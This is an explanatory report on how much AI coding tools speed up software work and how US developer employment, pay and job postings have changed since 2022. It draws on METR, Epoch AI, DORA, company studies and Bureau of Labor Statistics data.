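METR's ordering, which puts value between the two speed-ups, depends on people knowing where AI helps them and choosing their work accordingly. Developers who overestimate the help, as those in the 2025 trial did, may switch to work that AI does not speed up.

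An employer would use the speed-up on old work to work out how many fewer hours the existing workload needs, and the gain in value to work out how much more the same staff can contribute. The speed-up on new work overstates both.

### What developers report

METR surveyed technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately how AI affected the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI.

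Only 87 of the 349 respondents to METR's survey were software engineers. The others included academics, researchers, founders and managers. About 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to do so. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have learned to discount their impressions, or they may have overcorrected.

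Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more of the questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, around the time when developers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI. The two groups did different work, so the respondents may have been right, but the difference is a reason to treat the larger figures for 2026 as optimistic.

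### Estimates from finished work

Another approach is to estimate how long work done with AI would have taken by hand. Amy Deng of METR analyzed 5,305 transcripts of seven METR employees using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts of each session. Deng measured the time with AI by counting every ten-minute period in which the employee typed at least one message.

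The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the employee. Deng regards these figures as soft upper bounds on the true gain. In most of the 34 cases she compared, the AI model's estimate of how long the work would take was higher than the human estimate. Employees also did work they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight pull requests by one employee, such work made up about 47 percent of the estimated hours.

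The employee with the largest saving ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Trials in which people do one task at a time could miss this kind of gain. But the extra tasks a developer gives to a second or third agent may be less valuable.

A speed-up on AI-assisted coding does not apply to the whole workday. Deng gives the example of a researcher who codes for four hours with a speed-up of 4 and spends another four hours in meetings. Without AI, the coding would have taken 16 hours and the whole day's work 20, so the overall speed-up is 2.5. But this assumes that the researcher would have wanted all 16 hours' worth of code. If the researcher had previously spent four hours a day coding and four in meetings, the same AI would cut that day's work from eight hours to five, a speed-up of 1.6.

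Epoch AI used a similar method on the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It studied 41 core contributors and asked three AI models to estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged more than an estimated 24 hours' worth of work on 8 percent of their active days.

The share was 2 percent a year earlier, but that is only about two of 101 days of work. The shares for the second half of 2025, 0.7 and 1.0 percent, are a more reliable baseline and make the increase look larger. Still, about 75 percent of days in the second quarter of 2026 had less than 12 hours' worth of work. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates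 was 2.5 times the lowest.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to get from the amount of code to the amount of useful work. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else the researcher does, and that each is less useful without more of the other. In his simplest model, output grows by

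U = M^β

where M is the growth in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is √8, or about 2.8.

Kwa's calculation treats a line of AI-written code as equal to a line of human code. If AI uses nearly twice as many lines for the same function, a more detailed version of the model gives an estimate of only 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree with him. That estimate applies to researchers at a leading AI company, who have early access to the strongest models and probably gain more than most developers.

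### Tests of coding agents in 2026

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) is the largest study of agents at an ordinary software employer, and it is observational. It followed Microsoft engineers who began using Claude Code or GitHub Copilot CLI early that year, and used the output of colleagues who never tried either tool to estimate how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without them. Over nearly four months, adopters merged 24 percent more than this estimate, with an interval from 14.5 to 33.7 percent. All of them already had access to older versions of Copilot, so the figure measures the gain from agents on top of earlier AI tools.

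The engineers chose to adopt the agents and may have had other reasons to produce more in those months. Murphy-Hill and colleagues checked their method by pretending the rollout had happened in October 2025, and they found almost no effect, as they should have. That makes an error in the method less likely but does not rule out some other change among the adopters in January. Some engineers said they had taken on larger changes than they would have attempted before, so part of the increase is new work. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

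An increase in pull requests does not necessarily bring an equal increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that software releases increased much less than code did. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, attribute part of the gap to slower code review.

There is less randomized evidence on agents. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some had an agent that edited their code, and the others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The students with agents finished faster and met more of the requirements. But when they then had to extend their own program without the agent, they did little better than the chatbot group. They also knew less about how their code worked. The experiment used an older model,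 GPT-4.1, and students rather than professional developers, but it suggests that the time saved on the first version of a program can overstate the time saved over the program's life.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a larger trial, of social scientists rather than developers. The company gave 400 researchers Claude Code for two months. After six months, they had started 14 percent more empirical projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Researchers in the control group could also use AI, and 25 percent of them used it to clean data, compared with 34 percent of those given Claude Code, so the comparison may understate how much the agent helped those who used it.

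In a much larger trial in August 2026, described in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT services company to weaker AI, stronger AI or no AI. Half of the programming tasks came with formal specifications, and for the other half participants had to work out the requirements from an interview with a nontechnical colleague. The researchers expected AI to help less on the interview tasks, but they have not yet published results. They also removed tasks that the best model could solve at the first attempt, so the trial may understate the gain on the simplest routine work.

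### Routine work and complex work

*Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (Mersch, Johns and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-month study at the industrial company Siemens, where 500 volunteers could use Claude Code and answered regular surveys. In about 89 percent of responses, volunteers said the tool contributed moderately or significantly to efficiency. Reported gains were similar for routine and complex tasks.

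On more specific questions, about 73 percent of responses were positive about the agent's ability to understand large bodies of code, but only 59 percent were positive about its ability to restructure them. At another company in the same paper, developers used an agent to write all their code in an unfamiliar programming language. They produced prototypes quickly, but the agent often failed on detailed work behind the user interface, and many developers could not explain the resulting code.

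*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) compared the work of professional engineers with and without an agent over two days at a company. With the agent, the engineers did not complete more tasks, work faster or write programs that functioned better. Their inexperience with agents was a major reason, and the gap in code quality narrowed on the second day. But the agent helped with repetitive code once the engineers understood the task.

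For routine software work, the evidence supports a speed-up of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Early company experiments with tools that only completed code found speed-ups close to the lower figure. The upper figure is the median claim in METR's survey. It is probably too high as an average, but not for well-specified tasks that an agent can finish alone. Some developers will save far more time on particular tasks, especially if they run several agents.

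For complex work, or work with unclear requirements, a reasonable estimate is that developers work about 0.8 to 1.6 times as fast with AI as without it. The low end comes from METR's first trial, in which many tasks were small but required detailed knowledge of a large project. The high end is the optimistic end of the interval for returning developers in the second trial. The high end is less certain because developers withheld some of the tasks on which AI helps most, and no completed trial covers the newest models. The effect on unfamiliar work is harder to estimate. Beginners and newcomers can get a first version much faster with AI, but later changes may take them longer if they do not understand the code.

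The effect on a whole project is smaller. Mersch and colleagues put code-related tasks at 30 to 40 percent of project time. If AI made all of these tasks 1.3 to 3 times as fast and did not help with anything else, the whole project would go about 1.07 to 1.36 times as fast, taking 7 to 27 percent less working time. Even if these tasks took no time, the project would go only 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast.

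## Why does faster coding not produce equally more software?

When AI speeds up one part of a job, the parts that stay the same limit the total gain. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of working time originally spent on the part that got faster, and s is the speed-up on that part. Suppose coding takes 30 of every 100 hours and AI makes it three times as fast. Coding then takes 10 hours and the other work still takes 70, so the whole job takes 80 hours, 1.25 times as fast as before. If AI could write the code instantly, the job would still take 70 hours, about 1.43 times as fast as before.

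The formula assumes that faster coding doesn't change how long the other work takes. If 5 of the 100 hours go to reviewing code, and AI-written code takes twice as long to review, the job takes 85 hours instead of 80, and the speed-up falls from 1.25 to 1.18.

### How much of the week goes to coding?

Estimates of p range from about a tenth to more than half, mostly because researchers define "coding" differently. In *Time Warp* (2025), Microsoft developers reported spending about 11 percent of their week on coding, 12 percent on meetings and communication, 9 percent on debugging, 6 percent on designing new systems and 5 percent on code review. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) followed only 21 developers, who reported spending 29 percent of their time writing code, 17 percent in meetings, 14 percent debugging and 10 percent running tests. *Knowledge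 Activation* (2026) cites an estimate of over 60 percent for coding, defined broadly to include debugging and restructuring existing code.

| What counts as coding | Share of time | Total speed-up if AI makes it 3 times as fast | Limit if AI makes it instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Microsoft developers | 11% | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| Writing code, 21 developers | 29% | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| Writing code, debugging and running tests, same 21 developers | 53% | 1.55 | 2.14 |
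| Coding in the broad sense | 60% | 1.67 | 2.50 |

Tools that only completed lines of code could speed up little besides typing. Coding agents also debug and run tests, so the lower rows describe them better, and p can grow as agents take on more kinds of work.

Using agents also creates work. Becker and colleagues labeled screen recordings of 74 tasks from METR's early-2025 trial. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. A realistic value of s has to account for that time.

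### Deciding and reviewing

Before anyone writes code, someone has to decide what to build. Once the code is written, colleagues review it, test it with the rest of the program and check it for security problems. The company then releases it and fixes whatever breaks.

Faster coding helps a little with deciding what to build, because a team can build a rough version of an idea instead of debating it. It may not produce better ideas, though. A commenter on Kwa's note about Anthropic wrote that they could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

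Some of the design work has moved into code review. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026. Of the 322 who answered questions about how review had changed, 56 percent said they spent more effort checking that a pull request solved the right problem, while 15 percent disagreed. Interviewees explained that developers use AI to try out a design quickly and then submit it without discussing it first.

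AI can also review code, but developers who used it for this found it no easier to keep up with the number of pull requests. AI review may still help, since the people with the most to review may be the most likely to try it.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized maker of business software from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. That number approached double only in April 2026. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent on starting to use AI and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times the earlier level after adjusting for changes that affected everyone. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase.

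The number of pull requests per reviewer at the company about doubled. Automated reviewers soon covered more of them than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The company did not have to undo or repair a larger share of its changes, so lighter review did no measurable harm during the study. Review therefore seems to be a softer limit than Amdahl's law suggests, because a firm can choose to do less of it. Some harm could take years to appear, since developers also learn about each other's code through review.

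Open-source projects have less control over how much code arrives. In the survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 percent of reviewers said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. About a quarter called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers from the engineering-analytics company Faros AI, which compared teams by how much they used AI. Teams with high use merged 98 percent more pull requests but completed only 21 percent more tasks. Their pull requests were 154 percent larger, review took 91 percent longer, and bugs rose by 9 percent. Teams that use AI heavily may differ from others in other ways, so AI may not have caused all of these differences. But the gap between 98 and 21 percent is a good reason not to treat pull requests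 as finished work.

### Testing, security and release

Google's DORA research program surveys technology workers about how their teams deliver software. It measures throughput by how quickly and often changes reach users and how fast teams recover from failed releases. It measures instability by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned responses to an incident. In 2024, people who used more AI reported lower throughput and more instability. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), with nearly 5,000 respondents, found that greater AI use was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability. Friction at work was about the same for heavier and lighter AI users, according to a DORA finding quoted by the analyst firm RedMonk.

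DORA relies on what people report about their own teams, but studies that look at public code directly also find more code and somewhat lower quality. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) examined open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor. The projects added about 29 percent more lines on average, but the increase was statistically significant only in the first two months. Their code also became more complex and triggered more warnings from automatic checkers, and these changes lasted.

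*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) compared projects that went straight to coding agents with projects that already had AI in their code editors. The projects new to AI made 36 percent more commits (saved sets of changes) and added 77 percent more lines of code. Those that already had AI tools showed no significant gain in either. Complexity rose in both groups, by 35 and 43 percent, and complex code generally takes longer to change.

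Good practice seems to reduce the loss of quality. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) graded projects on how well they had set up their AI tools, for example by storing written instructions for agents alongside the code. Quality fell most in the least prepared projects. Better-prepared projects added more code and lost less quality, though the heaviest users of agents still accumulated duplicated code.

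Security checks are harder to shorten, because a missed flaw can do far more harm than the saved time is worth. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which developers with AI help introduced exploitable flaws up to 67 percent of the time, against 27 percent for developers without it. Current models are probably better than the ones studied. For now, organizations disagree about whether people should review code. Newman and colleagues note that the Debian project, which produces a widely used operating system, requires human review of every pull request, while the software company StrongDM forbids human review in its instructions to agents.

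### How widely and how deeply developers use AI

Nearly all developers now have access to AI tools. In DORA's 2025 survey, 95 percent of respondents relied on AI. In a European survey by the job site DevITJobs, 94 percent said their workplace used AI tools and 59 percent said it used them extensively (Salivio 2026, *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills*).

Fewer developers use AI heavily. In the DevITJobs survey, 45 percent of respondents wrote half or less of their code themselves, and only 16 percent wrote less than a tenth. Most (59 percent) always checked the AI's output. Coding agents had also reached fewer projects than AI tools in general. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes and Matricon (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of agents and estimated that 22 to 29 percent had used them, only months after agents became widely available. The share is probably much higher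 by now.

The share of code that AI writes varies greatly between companies. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests labeled as AI-authored went from almost none to about 90 percent by April 2026. The company paid for AI tools without limits on seats or usage, and they regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry. Even there, doubling took ten months. It would probably take longer at a large bank or insurer, which must first negotiate a contract and get the tool through a security review.

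Firms that have AI tools do not always know how to use them. Giray and colleagues surveyed 204 practitioners in 38 countries during 2025 and found that 80 percent used generative AI regularly. Many of their employers provided the tools, but fewer offered training or set clear goals, and most teams had no objective measure of productivity or quality.

### Do firms have to reorganize first?

Economists' general explanation for such delays is that a new technology pays off only after firms change how they work. They give the example of computers. The large investments of the 1970s to 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganized workflows, trained people in new skills and let lower-level staff make more decisions.

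Much of the evidence on AI coding fits this account. DORA's 2025 report describes an AI pilot at Adidas, which has nearly a thousand developers. Teams that could change and release their own part of the software independently gained 20 to 30 percent, while teams whose work depended on the company's central business system gained little or nothing. At the company with the doubling goal, gains grew as developers became more experienced with the tools, and He and colleagues saw no clear jump after any of three major model releases. If better models were enough, output should have risen soon after each release.

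Firms took decades to become more productive with computers, but they seem to be learning to produce more code with AI much faster. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), DORA now describes a dip in productivity during the first one to three months, followed by a rise. The company studied by He and colleagues doubled its pull requests in less than a year. However, the gains barely reached that company's older code, and established firms have a lot of older code.

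Reported gains have also not risen steadily with experience. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers saving at least ten hours a week fell from 68 to 26 percent in a year. Only 28 percent said their work had noticeably less friction than before AI. Developers may have become more realistic about their savings, or they may have spent the saved hours checking more code. Either would mean the earlier estimates overstated how much time was free for building more software.

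### Has total output risen?

The total amount of code has risen sharply. A footnote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives about one billion commits on GitHub in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, about 14 times the 2025 weekly average.

A fourteenfold rise is far larger than any gain measured among working developers, including the doubling at He and colleagues' company, so it can't come only from the same people finishing more of the same work. Agents may save their changes more often than people do, and people who never programmed before can now produce code. Neither is strong evidence that companies have finished more useful software.

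Comparing commit counts before and after a project adopts an agent is also misleading. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, includes ten projects that independently adopted the same agent and whose combined commits rose from 270 to 1,841. According to the study, gaps in the data can inflate such comparisons. Many of the projects also had almost no history before they adopted the agent, so their commit counts were almost certain to rise.

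Releases are closer than code to what customers receive, and Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that releases increased much less than code did. Counts of new applications and software packages would also help, but only with some measure of use, because AI makes it easy to publish software that nobody wants. The evidence so far suggests that the amount of code has risen a great deal and the amount of finished software much less.

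### The case of Anthropic

Anthropic is the best counterexample to the idea that bottlenecks absorb most of the gain. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged there in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code merged per person, described in the previous section, almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In its March 2026 survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

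Amdahl's law cannot by itself explain an eightfold increase in code. Kwa supposes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would then only double the number of projects and the amount of code they needed. Researchers merged eight times as much code, so they must be using more code per project than before.

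Kwa's fuller model allows for this:

U = (β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

As before, U is the growth in output, β is the share of time spent coding before AI, and g is the speed-up on coding. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. When σ is 0, extra code cannot make up for that shortage at all, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the formula gives the simpler result from the previous section, an output gain of about 2.8.

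Nobody knows the true value of σ, but it has little effect on the estimated rise in output once the growth in code is known. For example, researchers might produce eight times as much code with AI. If σ is 0.5, they would shift time from coding to other work, so AI would have to make coding 23 times as fast, and their output would be 2.75 times as high. If σ is 2, they would spend most of their time coding, so coding would only have to be 4.8 times as fast, and their output would be 2.9 times as high.

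A bigger problem is that the new code may be worth less than the old. When Kwa assumes that AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, the gain falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. Wordier code, researchers coding more because they enjoy it, and code that is barely useful could push the gain below 2. His colleagues at METR, for instance, have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Kwa thinks the gain is probably still above 2.

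### Has AI progress at Anthropic doubled?

When researchers work faster, AI development speeds up by a smaller factor, because they also need computing power to run experiments. Kwa cites a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress depends slightly more on labor than on computing power. In that model, with the same amount of computing power, researchers who produce 2.8 times as much would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. To double the pace, they would need to produce about 3.5 times as much.

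METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how quickly the company's models improved. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR estimated that since October 2025 the models had improved on a combined benchmark score at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

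METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have multiplied it by about 1.8. This matches the figure in Kwa's note, but both estimates are too uncertain for the match to mean much. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points instead to the computing power used for experiments. He argues that Anthropic had good reason to expand it as AI made researchers faster, and that counting this expansion brings AI's share below half.

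Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But writing more code appears to have sped up Anthropic's progress, at least on well-specified tasks.

### Does an ordinary firm resemble an AI laboratory?

Anthropic differs from most employers of developers in ways that favor large gains. It has early access to new models and no code from before 2021. At the company in He and colleagues' study, much of the software was older, and the gains came mainly in projects begun since 2022. An AI laboratory can also check many of its results automatically by running an experiment and reading the score, whereas a firm that makes payroll software has to wait for complaints from customers or a tax authority.

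Anthropic says that human review became a new bottleneck as its staff produced more code, so even a firm with the best tools has this problem. It now has Claude check every proposed change before anyone can merge it. Anthropic found that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. This would save reviewers some work, but people or other tests would still have to catch the other two-thirds.

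The largest difference may be the share of time developers spend coding. If that share is 30 percent instead of Kwa's 50, his simpler formula gives a 23 percent gain in output when the amount of code doubles. Eight times as much code, which few ordinary firms are likely to be merging, would raise output to about 1.9 times its original level. Developers at Microsoft reported spending 11 percent of their week on coding. For them, eight times as much code would raise output by only about a quarter, unless AI also sped up the rest of their work.

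## What has happened to the number of developer jobs since 2022?

The United States has more software developers than it had when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Employers had about 1.53 million on staff in May 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software developers was the largest computer and mathematical occupation in May 2022* (2023). The same survey's latest count, for May 2025, was about 1.69 million, a rise of 10 percent. Over the same period, the number of computer programmers, whom the Bureau counts separately, fell by almost a third.

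| Occupation | May 2022 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,534,790 | 1,687,890 | +10.0% |
| Software testers and quality assurance analysts | 196,420 | 186,740 | −4.9% |
| Computer programmers | 132,740 | 92,230 | −30.5% |
| Web and digital interface designers | 97,350 | 113,330 | +16.4% |
| Web developers | 88,620 | 70,190 | −20.8% |
| All five | 2,049,920 | 2,150,380 | +4.9% |

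The five occupations together grew half as fast as developers alone. The wider group of computer and mathematical occupations grew by 5 percent and stayed at 3.4 percent of US employment. Some of the growth was in newer job titles such as data scientist, which went from 159,630 jobs in May 2022 to 262,440 in May 2025.

The Bureau pools three years of responses for each estimate, so the 2022 and 2025 figures should have no responses in common. This makes for a better comparison than one between neighboring years, whose figures share responses, but a sharp change during 2025 would barely show in it.

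Programmers lost about 40,500 jobs and developers gained about 153,000. Even if every lost programming job had been retitled as a developer job, developers would still have gained over 110,000. Programmer employment also began falling long before AI could write useful code. The number of programmers employed full time fell from 689,000 in 2000 to 485,000 in 2007, according to household survey figures in *Employed full time* (2026), republished by FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

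### Why the household survey counts more developers

The household survey, in which people describe their own jobs, gives higher totals. *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) puts the number of developers at a record 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared.

The rise was probably smaller than that. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*, 2.33 million people were working as developers or looking for such work in an average month of 2025, and 76,000 of them were unemployed. The February figure is 11 percent higher than the remaining 2.25 million, and developer employment is unlikely to have grown that fast. The survey's sample is small, and its population estimates change each January without a revision of the earlier data, which can make a count jump.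 From late 2022 to the 2025 average, developer employment rose by about 150,000, or a little under 3 percent a year, which is close to the rate in the employer survey.

Monthly figures for the technology workforce can swing even more. Employment in technology occupations rose by 260,000 in April 2026, CIO Dive reported, citing the industry association CompTIA's analysis of the Bureau's data. In July it fell by 26,000, according to CBINEWS's *美国就业市场整体下滑，但科技行业逆势增岗，软件开发岗最多* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade press. One month of such data can support few conclusions about AI.

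The surveys also differ on the total number of developers. In 2025 the household survey has 2.25 million, a third more than the 1.69 million in the employer survey. As with programmers, the gap probably has more to do with classification than with the self-employed, whom the employer survey leaves out. The household survey has only about 72,000 employed software testers, compared with 186,740 in the employer survey, so many testers may appear in it as developers. It also has 28 percent more people in computer and mathematical occupations as a whole, which suggests that most of the difference is not specific to developers. The gap is proportionally larger for programmers, with about 381,000 in the household survey and 92,230 in the employer survey.

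### Unemployment and pay

In 2025, 3.3 percent of developers were unemployed, compared with 4.3 percent of all workers. The rate for web developers was 10.6 percent, but that figure is based on a small number of people, since the survey found only about 74,000 web developers in the labor force.

Developers' average pay rose 11.4 percent, from $132,930 in May 2022 to $148,100 in May 2025, slightly less than the 12.7 percent rise for all occupations. Programmers' average pay rose only 2.3 percent. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median developer earned $133,080 in May 2024 and 2.2 percent more a year later. The employer survey behind these figures does not count most bonuses as wages, so a cut in bonuses would not show up in them.

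If AI had sharply reduced the demand for developers, their pay would probably have fallen further behind. Crane and Soto looked for a break in coders' wages around 2022 and found none. They warn that average pay can hide a change in who is employed. If firms hire fewer beginners, the remaining staff are older and better paid, so average pay rises even if nobody gets a raise.

### Job postings fell, then partly recovered

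Employers advertise far fewer developer jobs than they did in early 2022, and the number fell before most of the recent progress in AI coding. Indeed's job postings index compares the seven-day average number of postings, adjusted for the season, with the number on February 1, 2020, just before the pandemic (FRED, *Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, 2026). An index of 80 means 20 percent fewer postings than on that date.

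Indeed Hiring Lab, the research group of the job site Indeed, found that software postings rose by almost 15 percent between late February 2025 and June 2026, while postings for all jobs fell by 7 percent. Software postings went from about 37 percent below their pre-pandemic level to 27.5 percent below it, and would have to rise by a further 38 percent to return to that level. Postings for all jobs were about at their pre-pandemic level in June 2026.

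Indeed Hiring Lab started its comparison on the day Anthropic launched Claude Code and suggests that the rebound's timing may not be a coincidence. The overlap is weak evidence that coding agents caused the rebound, and the lab acknowledges that many other things influenced the market. Jobs with AI in the title made up 37 percent of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026, so some of the new demand came from firms that wanted people to work on or with AI. Senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the increase.

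From May 2022 to May 2026, job postings fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those where AI is estimated to be able to do the most of the work. In the last of those four years, postings rose most in those same occupations. Indeed Hiring Lab did not adjust for other differences between occupations, and it notes that postings for exposed occupations had begun to fall before ChatGPT came out.

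Two later sources suggest that the rebound had slowed by the second half of 2026. CompTIA counted 271,483 new postings for technology jobs in April 2026, the most in three years, and nearly 260,000 in July. Its vice president of research, Seth Robinson, said that new postings were leveling off after growing throughout the year. In November, Rachitsky (2026) wrote in *State of the tech job market* that "engineering demand has stalled", based on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide and the job changes of 124 million professionals. CompTIA and Rachitsky cover different sets of jobs from Indeed's index, and none of the three sources includes every employer of developers.

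Other countries have had a similar rebound. Indeed Hiring Lab found that software's share of all job postings rose from January 2025 to June 2026 in most of the large, developed economies it examined, but not in Germany or France. The rise was most consistent in English-speaking countries. Software's share can rise even while software postings fall, if other postings fall faster. It also does not directly measure how many developers have jobs in those countries.

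Employment did not fall with job postings because firms advertise both new positions and replacements for people who leave. If fewer people change jobs, firms post fewer vacancies even if headcount stays the same.

### Coder employment before and after ChatGPT

Growth of 3 percent a year would be healthy in most occupations. To see whether it is low for programming jobs, Crane and Soto compared the growth of coder employment before and after ChatGPT. They counted everyone in an occupation with a high programming score in the O*NET database as a coder. These occupations make up 3.7 percent of US employment. For about 40 occupations without a score, they trained a statistical model to predict one from the occupation's list of tasks, and for about 80 leftover categories they used the scores of related occupations.

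About a third of coders work in computer systems design, an industry made up largely of firms that write software under contract for other companies. Nearly half of all coders work in industries that Crane and Soto called coder-intensive, meaning that more than 10 percent of the workers are coders. The rest are spread across other industries, such as banking and manufacturing.

Their first analysis fits two straight lines to monthly coder employment, one before and one after November 2022:

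ln eₜ = α + β₁Dₜ + β₂t + β₃(Dₜ × t) + εₜ

eₜ is the number of coders in month t, and ln is the natural logarithm, which turns steady percentage growth into a straight line. Dₜ is 0 before November 2022 and 1 from then on. β₂ is the growth rate before ChatGPT, and β₃ is the change in the growth rate afterward. β₁ measures any sudden jump in the number of coders in November 2022. α sets the starting level, and εₜ is the gap between the data and the fitted line in month t.

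In 133 months of data, coder employment grew by 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and by about 1.0 percent a year afterward, an estimated slowdown of 3.9 percentage points. Total private employment grew by about 1.3 percent a year in the earlier period. Excluding the worst of the pandemic, from January 2020 to June 2021, left the result almost unchanged. Excluding 2022 and 2023, in case employers reacted before or after ChatGPT's release, gave a slowdown of 3.3 points.

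| Industries | Growth before ChatGPT, per year | Growth after, per year | Slowdown, in points | Slowdown after removing industry growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.9% | 1.0% | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Coder-intensive | 6.1% | −0.1% | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Other | 3.9% | 1.9% | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The slowdown was greatest in coder-intensive industries, where coder employment stopped growing. But many of these industries had other problems in 2022. If a software company loses customers and lays off a tenth of its staff in every role, its coders lose jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. The last column of the table corrects for this.

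### Comparing coders with their colleagues

Crane and Soto estimated how many coders there would have been if coder employment had grown as fast as the rest of the workforce in the same industries. For each month, they calculated

zₜ = Σᵢ sᵢ,ₜ₋₁ × gᵢ,ₜ

where sᵢ,ₜ₋₁ is the share of coders who worked in industry i the month before, and gᵢ,ₜ is the growth of that industry's employment, leaving out coders. The symbol Σᵢ means adding up the results for all industries.

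Suppose 60 percent of coders work in software and 40 percent in banking. If employment of other workers grows by 1 percent in software and 3 percent in banking, coder employment would have to grow by 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 percent to keep pace. If it grows by only 0.5 percent, coders have fallen 1.3 percentage points behind their colleagues.

Crane and Soto compounded these monthly growth rates into a counterfactual series, an estimate of coder employment without any change specific to coders. They set it equal to actual employment in November 2022 and refitted the two-line model to the difference between the actual and counterfactual series. Relative to the counterfactual, coder employment grew about 3.2 points a year more slowly after ChatGPT's release than before.

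The method assumes that an industry keeps the same mix of occupations when it grows or shrinks for ordinary reasons, such as a change in demand. Crane and Soto tested it on cases whose causes economists already understand. They attributed the decline of sewing machine operators mainly to the shrinking of their industry, as trade reduced US textile production. For telephone operators and bookkeepers, they found large losses specific to the occupation, which fits the view that technology replaced much of their work.

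Bank tellers are a more complicated case. Their employment had been roughly flat since about 1980, but Crane and Soto's method found a large loss specific to tellers, because they became a much smaller share of bank staff as cash machines spread. Cash machines also made it cheaper to open branches, and the new branches needed some tellers. The method cannot detect this kind of link between a technology and the growth of the industry that uses it. If AI made software companies expand, the growth of their other staff would raise the number of coders expected without AI, and the method would show a loss relative to that number even if AI had created coding jobs overall.

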